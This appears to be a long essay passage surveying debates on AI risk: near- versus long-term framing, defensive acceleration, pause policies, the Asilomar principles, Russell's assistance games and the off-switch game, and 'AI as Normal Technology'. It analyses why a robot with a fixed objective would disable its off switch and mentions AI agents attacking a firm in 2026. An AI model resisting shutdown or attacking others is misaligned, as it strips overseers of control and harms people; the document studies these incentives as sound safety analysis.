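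Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that the labels run together four separate choices about what to study:

- **Capabilities:** current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future.
- **Certainty:** problems that people understand fairly well or more speculative ones.
- **Extremity:** effects of every size or mainly the very large ones.

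Near-term and long-term problems differ by degree, and a single problem can be near-term in one respect and long-term in another. For example, facial recognition is already used to watch minority populations in China, and the harm is well documented, so in that respect the problem is near-term. But surveillance could also help a totalitarian regime last for generations, which would make it one of the largest long-term harms. Prunkl and Whittlestone say they work mostly on the lasting effects of AI that already exists or soon will, because other researchers have neglected those effects.

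The labels also lead people to answer arguments that nobody made. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used survey data to argue that experts didn't expect superhuman AI soon. He concluded that the philosopher Nick Bostrom was wrong to call it a threat to human existence. But Bostrom's argument didn't depend on when superhuman AI would arrive. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two men really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the danger at that point.

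Some disagreements remain after this sorting. Some people think we owe most to people alive today or to the worst off, while others give future generations equal weight. A researcher with a fixed budget may also have to choose between a well-understood harm and a speculative catastrophe. The fourth premise can hold despite these disagreements, because it requires only that some goals serve both camps.

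Clarke and Whittlestone give one such goal, which is to keep people in control of the decision to start a war. They describe border patrol systems that accidentally fire on one another and escalate a conflict no government wanted. Fairly simple machines could do this, and more capable ones could do it on a larger scale, so the goal is worth pursuing whichever forecast is right.

### One measure, different reasons

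Stix and Maas suggest that the camps could work together through an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law in which people support the same measure for different reasons without resolving their differences. This approach suits cases where the theoretical disagreement looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights came about this way.

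Stix and Maas apply the idea to the publication of AI research that others could misuse. A researcher worried about fraud and misinformation and another worried about the eventual open release of very advanced systems can both support a norm that scientists consider misuse before they publish. Stix and Maas also see room for similar agreements on military AI, on protecting public debate from disinformation, and on protecting citizens from surveillance and covert influence. Pinker and Alexander come close to such an agreement, since both call for regulation but disagree about almost every possible reason for it.

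Stix and Maas argue that unity matters by contrasting two other sciences. In 1975 biologists met to set common standards for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, and their openness informed policy for years. In 2003 two leading figures in nanotechnology quarrelled publicly, and the field became known for a caricature of its disputes. The contrast makes it plausible that a public feud can harm a field, but a few chosen cases can't establish that unity produces influence, since a field may unite because its problem is simple.

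Such agreements can also break down without warning. Suppose both camps support compulsory testing before a company releases a model, one to catch bias and the other to catch dangerous capabilities. Their cooperation will end if the regulator can afford only one kind of test. Stix and Maas admit this weakness. They also warn that a quick agreement on one policy may end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy, so they recommend these agreements only as a stopgap.

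### Speeding up defence

Some goals concern which technologies to build first. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. A method for making a vaccine within weeks is worth far more if doctors have it before someone engineers a virus than if they get it two years afterwards.

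Buterin builds on this principle under the name "d/acc". The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. He wants people to build tools that make defence easier than attack, without giving more power to a central authority. He thinks the two aims support each other. Switzerland, for example, can leave major decisions to referendums partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. People who are easy to attack tend to end up under a strong ruler who promises to protect them.

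His examples include tougher physical infrastructure, secure software, and Community Notes, a system on the social network X that displays corrections only when users from across the political spectrum approve them. In polls he ran on three platforms about a technology too dangerous for everyone to use, respondents overwhelmingly preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly, though people who follow a cryptocurrency founder probably distrust monopolies more than most people do.

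In his 2025 essay Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that dies out because buildings filter their air and people carry cheap virus tests. To illustrate how these defences combine with invented numbers, suppose that each infected person would infect three others, and that filters halve this to 1.5. If 60% of infected people then test themselves, stay at home and infect nobody, the average falls to 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6, and the outbreak shrinks. Without the filters it would be 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and the outbreak would grow. Buterin claims that d/acc applies well even if worries about AI prove largely unfounded. He is clearly right about air filters, which would also reduce ordinary flu and so are worth having even if nobody ever uses AI to design a virus.

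*Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) credits Buterin with combining ideas usually seen as opposed, such as slowing down and going faster. Buterin's essay also inspired a start-up programme for defensive technology, which 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, promoted in an interview with him. Start-ups won't be enough, though. For example, everyone who enters a public building benefits from clean air, so no single visitor has much reason to pay for the filter. Buterin himself says that profit won't lead companies to the right technologies, so governments or donors will have to pay for many of them.

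A more serious problem is that many tools serve both attack and defence. A program that finds software flaws can help the owner repair them or a criminal exploit them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI built for defence may also speed up offence, sometimes in unpredictable ways. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI often favours the attacker, because a cure takes longer to develop than a pathogen, and because an intruder needs only one flaw while the defender has to close them all. If a system has 100 flaws and its owner independently repairs each with 99% probability, the chance that none is left is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that chance to 95%, the owner would need a success rate of about 99.95% on each flaw. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that defensive acceleration is hopeless, because some future weapons may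 be much easier to build than to defend against.

Buterin admits that people will classify some technologies wrongly, but he thinks unclear cases don't refute the principle. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) makes the problem more manageable by asking how AI shifts the balance rather than which side is ahead overall. An air filter shifts it towards defence whoever owns one. A flaw-finding program shifts it towards defence if software owners get it first and can fix the flaws quickly, and towards attack if criminals get it while hospitals still run software that nobody maintains. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends spreading tools that mainly help defenders and withholding those that would help an attacker cause a catastrophe. The d/acc rule is still sound, but fewer technologies count as safe under it than its supporters might hope.

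The other difficulty is time. Buterin says the best criticism of his first essay came from AI safety researchers, who argued that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, people can't build all these defences in time and will also have to slow the dangerous work. In 2025 he responded by proposing legal liability for harm. Unusually, his proposal would also make owners of computers liable if an AI hijacks their machines to do damage, which would give every power company a reason to secure its systems.

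If liability proved too weak, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval every week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so the bodies couldn't favour one company. But any one of them could halt most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, and that much central power is in tension with his philosophy of decentralisation.

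### Two worlds and four policies

A decision table can test whether a measure is worth having under different forecasts. Suppose that AI will turn out either ordinary, about as important as the internet, or transformative, with systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Governments can choose one of four policies:

- They carry on as now.
- They agree on a full pause in frontier development, and everyone observes it.
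- They settle for a half pause, which only the more careful companies observe.
- They let development continue with shared safeguards: independent testing, compulsory reporting of accidents, and better defences for hospitals and power grids.

The scores below are invented, and 0 stands for life as it is today. The last two columns give the expected score if the chance of transformative AI is 10% or 50%.

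| Policy | AI ordinary | AI transformative | Expected at 10% | Expected at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | +10 | −50 | +4 | −20 |
| Full pause | −5 | +40 | −0.5 | +17.5 |
| Half pause | +3 | −60 | −3.3 | −28.5 |
| Shared safeguards | +12 | −20 | +8.8 | −4 |

Shared safeguards are better than carrying on as now, whether AI turns out to be ordinary or transformative. If it is ordinary, they are slightly better because hospitals suffer fewer break-ins and people trust the products more. If it is transformative, they prevent some disasters but not all. People who are sure of either outcome should therefore prefer the safeguards, and they can do so without convincing each other.

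But they are not always the best policy. With these scores, the full pause does better once the chance of transformative AI exceeds about 22%. Governments could also build the defences during a pause.

The half pause does worse than carrying on in both worlds, even though it looks like a sensible compromise between carrying on and stopping. When the careful companies stop, the public loses much of what they would have produced, and the careless companies take the lead. If the chance of transformative AI is above about 7%, the half pause is the worst of the four policies.

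Different scores would change these results. If the companies that stopped were the ones setting the pace, a half pause might gain time and score −40 in the transformative world. It would then beat carrying on whenever the chance of that world exceeded about 41%. Andreessen would probably object to the +12 for safeguards, because he expects regulation to stifle useful products. If safeguards scored only +6 in the ordinary world, they would do 4 points worse than carrying on there, but still 30 points better in the transformative world. They would then be the better choice whenever the chance of the transformative world exceeded about 12%. The fourth premise is thus a claim about particular measures, and its supporters have to defend each one separately.

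### The look of balance

People may also choose a middle position because it makes them look reasonable. Masley (2026), in *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn’t feel like choosing options*, admits to a similar tendency. He is cheerful by temperament and likes markets, so he is drawn to the view that AI will make the world very strange without endangering it. He compares this to taking a little effective altruism and a little techno-optimism from a buffet and admiring his own taste. He thinks the same impulses would have led him to play down both world wars before they began.

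An intermediate position is especially tempting in this way because its holder can seem moderate to both sides, but a bad motive for holding a position doesn't make it false. It is better to check whether the person would change policy if the evidence changed. With the original scores in the table, someone who raises their estimate of the chance of transformative AI from 10% to 50% should move from shared safeguards to a full pause. Someone who recommends the half pause at both figures is probably choosing it because it looks moderate.

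When Masley was a schoolteacher, he let the evidence decide how alarmed to be, which is a good model. In early 2020, about a week and a half before his school closed for COVID, he told his pupils to take their belongings home every day, while most of his colleagues were laughing at the idea of a closure. If the school had stayed open, the pupils would only have carried some books home unnecessarily. On another occasion, when someone sent an anonymous threat of a shooting, he went to work as usual because such threats are nearly always false.

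### Early work on distant problems

The AI researcher Andrew Ng once compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a problem nobody can work on productively before anyone has set foot there. *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (Agar, 2016) argues more carefully against Bostrom, who wanted to delay human-level AI until researchers knew how to control a superintelligence.

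Agar distinguishes problems that people can reasonably expect to solve from those they can't. In 2015 the best electric car could travel 435 kilometres on one charge. People could expect engineers to reach 600 kilometres by continuing their work, without knowing how to build the battery themselves. By contrast, nobody has any idea how to fetch a live Tyrannosaurus from the past. Agar puts controlling AI in the same class as the battery. He expects progress in AI to supply the solution, so he thinks delaying AI would also delay the solution.

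Agar expects this because machines will learn to act in the world only gradually. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name New Zealand's second-largest city but couldn't plan a trip there. He argues that the first AI agents will be clumsy, so people will notice and correct bad behaviour. If a system for cancer research formed the goal of giving people cancer, people would notice when it started recommending tobacco and sunbeds. They would have many chances to try again, and as the agents improved, the agents would also keep one another in check.

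In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another firm. This partly supports Agar, because people noticed the attack and survived to respond. But the agents were no longer clumsy, and they reached a real company before anyone stopped them. Agar also expected programmers to rewrite the offending lines of code, which they can't do when a system's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training.

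Ethics-first goals don't require delay, so they can be justified even if Agar is right that delay is a mistake. His own plan depends on such goals, because people can correct a misbehaving machine only after they have decided what counts as misbehaviour. Batteries improved because drivers wanted more range and anyone could measure it. Customers also pay for capable AI, but they have less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly hurt other people. Companies won't work as hard on control as on capability until someone makes control a goal.

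Some early work will be wasted, as the $100 million threshold would have been. Stix and Maas think policy research usually stays useful longer than sceptics assume, and that harms from today's AI can leave a society more vulnerable to later systems. A country that learns to investigate AI accidents now will have trained investigators later, even if the technology has changed.

### Disagreement about ethics

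People who accept all four premises may still disagree about which ethical goals to set. Tasioulas thinks this is partly because there are many values, such as friendship, achievement, justice and mercy, and no common scale for ranking them. For example, teaching may suit a person better than surgery without being the single best career for her, because several others may be no worse.

Agreeing on ethical goals is easier than it first appears, because people can reject bad options without agreeing on the best one. A hospital's managers, doctors and patients may want different things from an AI system but all refuse one that sells medical records to advertisers, and that shared limit is already part of an ethics-first goal.

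Tasioulas also argues that people care about how a decision is made as well as whether it is correct. A patient may not mind whether a doctor or a machine diagnoses a cancer, as long as the diagnosis is accurate, but a defendant may reasonably want a human judge even if a machine would be less biased, because the judge can give reasons that another person understands and take responsibility for the sentence. He wants citizens to take part in such choices too, whereas a few large companies now account for most of the investment in AI research and largely set its direction. Not all citizens want that role, and he cites a poll in which 51% of Europeans favoured replacing at least some members of parliament with AI.

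The political philosopher John Rawls held that, since reasonable people disagree about ethical truth, they shouldn't justify political decisions with contested beliefs about it. Tasioulas replies that Rawls's approach doesn't avoid ethics, because what respect people owe one another when they disagree is itself an ethical question. He seems right, but his pluralism helps less when a committee must choose between two acceptable systems that would harm different people. The committee will need a vote or some other fair procedure, and the losers may still think the result wrong.

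People can also hide a disagreement by agreeing on vague wording. Stix and Maas compare the statement that AI developers "should ensure responsible AI development" with a certification scheme that names particular safety tests. A company can fail one of those tests, but it would be very hard to prove that it had broken a promise to be responsible. Stix and Maas think an agreement on the vague statement could be worse than none, because it discourages people from arguing about principles and still produces no policy.

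## The Asilomar principles and Russell's redefinition of the aim of AI research

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that began work in 2014, organised some of the earliest broad attempts to give AI research an ethical aim. Its president, Max Tegmark, has classified positions on AI and places himself in the group he calls the "beneficial-AI movement". The institute's requests grew from more safety research in 2015 to a new goal for the whole field in 2017, a six-month pause in 2023 and a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the 2015 and 2025 appeals, meanwhile tried to define mathematically what a beneficial machine would be.

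### The 2015 letter and its research list

The campaign opened in January 2015 with a letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Its signatories observed that AI research had so far concentrated on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose". They wanted researchers to work on the benefits to society as well as on capability, and stated their aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They didn't ask anyone to slow down. More than 70 specialists had signed by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. The total later passed 11,000.

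Yann LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose estimates of P(doom) are close to 0 and close to 100%, both signed the call for more research on making AI systems do what we want. The three founders of DeepMind, a leading AI company, also signed, as did Oren Etzioni and Nick Bostrom, a year before Etzioni disputed Bostrom's warning. They could all agree because people can want more research whatever they expect it to find. The wording also helped because it didn't say who "we" are, so even a dictator's surveillance system could meet the goal by doing what he wants.

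*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015), a document attached to the letter, turned the aim into research questions. Some concern economics and law, such as the order in which machines will take over jobs, or whether makers of self-driving cars would face 20,000 lawsuits over the remaining deaths if their cars halved the roughly 40,000 road deaths a year in the United States. The technical questions concern verification (proving that a system meets its formal requirements), validity (making sure that those requirements are the right ones), security (keeping attackers out) and control (being able to correct a system once it is running).

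Validity, the question of whether a system's requirements are the right ones, brings ethics into engineering. If a robot vacuum cleaner has the goal of cleaning up as much dirt as possible, and can empty its own container, its best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again forever. Engineers could prove that the robot meets its requirement perfectly, but the requirement should have been a clean floor. They can't detect this kind of mistake by proof, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check the requirement against.

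Russell, Dewey and Tegmark argued that a modest investment in safety research makes sense as long as the chance of human-level AI is not negligible, just as a homeowner buys insurance without expecting a fire. They didn't claim that such AI was near. Their argument is good, but only for modest measures. A family that pays $1,000 a year to insure its house wouldn't move out for a year because of the same risk of fire. The institute's later requests would involve far greater sacrifices, so justifying them requires a higher estimate of the likelihood or severity of harm.

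### Twenty-three principles

Two years later the institute held a conference at Asilomar in California, where the biologists had met in 1975 to set standards for recombinant DNA. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the conference produced a list of AI principles. The organisers collected views on how to manage AI from published reports and condensed them into a list. They surveyed the participants before the meeting and used the replies to rewrite the list. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles, added several and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one. The organisers then asked all the participants which versions they supported. At least 90% of participants supported each of the 23 principles on the final list.

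Each of the 23 Asilomar principles could have 90% support without 90% of participants agreeing with the whole list. If support for each principle were exactly 90% and objections were independent, only 0.9²³, or about 9%, of participants would have agreed with all 23. The real share was probably much higher, because the same few people tend to object to several principles.

Such a high threshold also favours wording that people can accept for different reasons. Stix and Maas would call this kind of agreement "incompletely theorized". One principle advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, because experts disagree about them. The computer scientist Dan Weld signed uneasily, because he thought the principle implied that superhuman AI was imminent and distracted people from job losses and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy, who works on computer security, welcomed it because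 his field prepares for the worst case.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) begin with the principle that research should aim for "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". In 2015 benefit had been a second aim alongside capability, but in the principles it became the aim itself. This puts the good first, as an ethics-first goal requires, but hardly describes what the good is. Nobody can count beneficial intelligence the way a hospital can count missed cancers, and a company that trains the most capable model it can will usually believe that the model is beneficial. Other principles add that AI should benefit as many people as possible and that everyone should share in the prosperity it creates, but they don't cover cases where one group gains at another's expense.

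Under the second principle, whoever invests in AI should also fund research on its beneficial use, such as how to protect systems from hackers, how to automate work without depriving people of income and purpose, and which values AI should follow. The principle sets no ratio between the two, so a company that spent $10 billion on training and $1 million on such research could claim to comply.

Under the fifth principle, teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. Suppose two laboratories each need six months to test a new model. If both test, neither falls behind, but if only one does, the other gains six months. Both may therefore skip the tests, though both would prefer that everyone tested. A promise to cooperate helps only if each laboratory can see whether the other is keeping it, and the principle doesn't provide for inspections.

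The last principle would allow superintelligence only if it serves "widely shared ethical ideals" and benefits everyone, not just a single country or company. Of all the principles, it comes closest to setting a condition that could stop a project.

### A machine that doesn't know what people want

Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) addresses the problem of the vacuum cleaner. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls the usual approach to AI the "standard model", in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. This works in chess, where the rules state the objective completely, but in ordinary life people always leave something out. He says this is why the third wish to a genie is to undo the first two. The omission is more dangerous when the machine is more capable, because the machine pursues the wrong objective more effectively and has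 a reason to stop anyone from interfering.

Russell thinks the mistake came from applying a definition of human intelligence to machines. It makes sense to call people intelligent when they achieve their own objectives, but people want machines to achieve human objectives. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he restates the three principles of his book:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
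2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

The mathematical version is an "assistance game" between a person and a robot. The robot's job is to maximise the person's payoff, but only the person knows what the payoff is. The robot starts with probabilities for what it might be and revises them as it observes what the person does, asks for or forbids. If the person carries a spider out to the garden instead of killing it, the robot should raise the probability that she cares about spiders, and check with her before using insecticide.

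In decision theory, uncertainty about an action's payoff usually makes no difference. Someone who thinks an action is worth either +10 or −20 can treat it as worth the average and make the same choice. The uncertainty matters when they can learn more before acting, for example from a person who can reach an off switch.

### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch because, as Russell puts it, it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, examines when this reason disappears. In the game, the robot can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to let it go ahead or press the switch.

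As an invented example, suppose that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and that the robot being off is worth 0. The person knows which value the action has, but the robot doesn't.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
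| Wait for a person who judges correctly | +10 | 0 | 6 |
| Wait for a person who errs 10% of the time | +9 | −2 | 4.6 |

Waiting is worth 6 because the person stops the action exactly when it would do harm. If she errs 10% of the time, she blocks some good actions and lets some bad ones through, and the value falls to 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 2 = 4.6. With an error rate of *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 14*e*, so it beats the alternatives as long as she errs less than about 43% of the time.

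Waiting is beneficial only because the person's decision is linked to what is good for her. If lightning interrupted the robot 40% of the time whatever it was doing, waiting would be worth 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2, which is worse than switching off. A robot with a fixed objective treats the person much like lightning. If it is certain that the action is worth +10, it gets 10 by acting and only 9 by waiting for someone who errs 10% of the time, so it has a reason to disable the switch.

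Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a milder model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under that model, someone who wrongly blocks the +10 action 10% of the time would let the −20 action through one time in 82, and waiting would be worth about 5.3.

The result is less comforting once the robot has learned a lot. Suppose it is 99% sure that the action is good. Acting at once is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7, and waiting for a faultless person is worth 9.9. The robot should then wait only if the person errs less than about 2% of the time, and few people are that reliable. Sometimes ignoring the person is desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a robot that is 99% sure for bad reasons would also ignore an adult's correct objection.

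In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from, so designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Companies may be tempted to err towards too little uncertainty, because they make money by selling useful products.

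The basic game also has only one decision, and the person is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, on the grounds that the original assumptions about both are typically unrealistic. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the players can see everything relevant. This matters for advanced AI because people may not understand its plans well enough to judge them. Someone who can only guess is wrong half the time, and in the first example, waiting for her decision is worth −1.

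Nobody yet knows how to train such carefully measured doubt into a modern AI system. In 2022 Russell thought it likely that AI would return within a decade to modular systems built on logic and probability, which would suit his proposal better. The decade isn't over, but the leading systems are still very large neural networks. The off-switch game is therefore more useful as a description of the goal than as a guide to building such a system.

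### Whose preferences, and when

A common objection is that somebody has to decide whose values go into the machine. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell replies that he knows of nobody in alignment research who wants to install a single universal set of values. His machine would learn what different people want rather than follow an ethical code he wrote. This answers the charge that he is imposing his own values, but it doesn't settle what the machine should do when people want different things. If a late party is worth +10 to Harriet and −6 to each of her two neighbours, the machine should stop the music, but only if the three scores are on the same scale. Russell lists this problem as unsolved, along with how to treat the preferences of people who enjoy having more than others and of people who enjoy others' suffering, the case in Tasioulas's Roman arena example.

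One option would be to have each machine serve only its owner. Russell rejects this because a loyal machine might do great harm for an owner who cares nothing for other people. The economist Robin Hanson disagrees in *Russell's Human Compatible*, arguing that people already hire loyal lawyers and accountants and rely on the law to restrain them. But the law restrains a lawyer partly because she fears prison and has a conscience. A loyal machine would have neither unless someone built in a concern for others, and then it would no longer serve only its owner.

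Preferences also change. Russell asks whether a machine in 2022 should have helped a person as she was then, as she would be in 2035, or some average of the two. A machine that gets credit for satisfying preferences could also gain by making them easier to satisfy. On a small scale, social media algorithms can learn to make their users more predictable in order to get clicks. Russell considers this another serious open problem, because babies have few of the preferences they will hold as adults, so every upbringing shapes them. Someone has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, since forbidding all influence isn't enough. That decision is an ethical judgement, which can't be derived from observing behaviour.

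Behaviour can also mislead simply because people make mistakes. A machine that watched someone lose at chess and assumed that people always choose well would conclude that the player wanted to lose. Russell proposes modelling how people really think, including their limits and their habit of committing to large goals before working out the details. This looks like a hard but ordinary research problem that psychologists and computer scientists can work on.

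### Principles without enforcement

There is no penalty for violating any of the Asilomar principles. A resolution in California's legislature recites them, as LegiScan records, but a resolution doesn't oblige a company to do anything. One principle is that countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. In September 2026, nine years after the principles were published, ministers and UN officials at a forum co-sponsored by the Future of Life Institute were still asking governments to start negotiating a treaty.

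Russell is fairly hopeful about agreeing standards, because one company's failure would damage a whole industry, which gives its competitors a reason to want rules. He thinks researchers must first settle on designs that policymakers can refer to. He is "less sanguine" about enforcement, because a criminal who wanted to take over the world could remove the safeguards, and governments have a poor record against malware. He also fears that people would gradually hand the running of civilisation to helpful machines and lose the ability to run it themselves, which would make an off switch little use.

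### The pause letter of 2023

By 2023 the Future of Life Institute itself thought the principles weren't working. Its *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) quotes the Asilomar principle that people should plan for advanced AI with care and resources that match its importance, and adds that this "is not happening". It describes the laboratories as caught in "an out-of-control race", which the fifth principle was supposed to prevent.

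The letter called on all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and that governments should impose a moratorium if this couldn't happen quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, with independent audits, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". More than 1,100 people had signed when Fortune (2023) reported on it, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of the AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture. The total later reached 31,810.

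The demand that everyone take part avoided the problems of a partial pause, but it also made the letter easy to ignore, since no company had to stop until its rivals did, and the laboratories carried on. Six months would also have been very short for writing rules that could show a system to be safe beyond reasonable doubt, when nobody knew how to test for that. The letter was more useful as a public statement that confidence in positive effects and manageable risks should come before capability. Employees of AI companies published their own appeal in July 2026.

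### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the institute launched a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports it. The preamble begins with the unprecedented health and prosperity that AI tools may bring, then lists fears that range from economic obsolescence and loss of freedom to human extinction.

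*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release from the Future of Life Institute, lists an unusually mixed group of supporters. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Russell, the economist Daron Acemoğlu, the prominent American right-wing figure Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, and Prince Harry and Meghan. About 1,500 people had signed when BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* appeared, and the count on the institute's site later passed 134,000.

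The institute published a poll of Americans at the same time, in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark's conclusion that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence doesn't follow, because the 95% include people with no opinion and people who want some rules but would still like their country to develop superintelligence first. The relevant figure is the 64%, which is a clear majority, though it comes from an organisation that was campaigning for that answer.

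A prohibition also needs a definition, and the campaign has two. The press release defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most cognitive tasks", while the preamble defines it as AI that does so significantly at "essentially all" of them. AI is already better than any human at some tasks, and a regulator using the press release's definition would have to stop a project well before a regulator using the preamble's.

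### A change of position or a change of facts

In its 2015 letter, the institute wanted to reap the benefits of AI while avoiding the pitfalls. In its 2025 statement, it called for a prohibition on what several leading companies are trying to build, which might suggest that it has joined the pessimists. Russell denies that the statement is a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures. He is right that the prohibition is conditional, but the statement does use the word "prohibition", and a conditional prohibition can be almost the same as a ban if the condition is hard enough to meet.

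The institute now expects far more capable AI, and sooner, because companies say openly that they intend to build superintelligence within a decade. It is more worried about the outcome on the present course and asks for much stronger action. But its view of steerability has barely changed. All four appeals assume that people can still choose, since a campaign for public consent would otherwise be pointless. Unlike a dystopian account, the statement doesn't claim that catastrophe is very probable, even if some of its supporters think so. It is therefore better to see it as an intermediate position applied to new facts. The last Asilomar principle already said that superintelligence should be developed "only" under certain conditions, and the statement makes those conditions more definite.

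A higher estimate of the danger would also explain the change in policy, as the invented decision table illustrates. But the 2015 insurance argument can't justify the new policy, because a prohibition could be extremely expensive.

Russell's own figures allow a rough estimate of the cost of delay. He estimates that general-purpose AI could raise everyone on Earth to a comfortable standard of living, and that this would be worth $13.5 quadrillion today at a 5% annual discount rate. A one-year delay would reduce that to about $12.9 quadrillion. If going ahead now carried a 20% risk of losing it all, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk below 16%. A ten-year delay would lose 39% of the value, so it wouldn't be worthwhile even if it removed the risk completely. But this counts only the new wealth. If extinction also destroyed something worth at least as much again, such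 as the lives of 8 billion people, a ten-year delay that removed the risk would be worthwhile. The loss from delay would also be smaller, since the statement leaves companies free to build AI tools for medicine and energy, which could deliver some of the gains in the meantime.

It is harder to tell whether the institute would ever support lifting the prohibition. At Asilomar it set a threshold of 90% agreement and polled everyone in the room. The statement doesn't specify what level of agreement counts as "broad scientific consensus" or whom to ask. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 51% of the answers put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more, so by any reasonable threshold there is no such consensus now. If that share fell to 5% after years of successful safety research, some signatories would probably think the condition met, while others would object because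 of the remaining 5%.

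## AI as Normal Technology and its authors' joint statement with AI 2027

The campaign to prohibit superintelligence assumes that companies might succeed in building it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think superintelligence is an incoherent idea as people usually describe it. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, sets out a different view of AI. Two weeks earlier, a group of forecasters had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. The forecasters then disputed six of the essay's theses in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by the AI Futures Project, and readers came to see the two groups as being at opposite ends of the debate. In November 2025, members of both groups published a joint statement agreeing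 on most of what they expected in the next few years.

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can have large effects. They reject both utopian and dystopian accounts of AI because both treat it as something like a separate species. They offer "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. The description is that today's AI is a tool whose effects depend on the people and institutions that use it. The prediction is that AI's transformative effects will take decades. The prescription is that people should keep control of AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor think requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. A person can accept one of these claims without the others. *AI 2027* largely accepts the description but rejects the prediction.

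The word "normal" has misled many readers. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Yascha Mounk objected that something on the scale of electricity still seems pretty abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) admit in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will greatly change work but not end it. In conference slides with the same title, Narayanan gives radiology as an example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect radiology to grow for decades, though nobody seems to have identified a skill at which radiologists still beat AI. Narayanan suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. He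 predicts that most work will eventually consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control.

### From invention to diffusion

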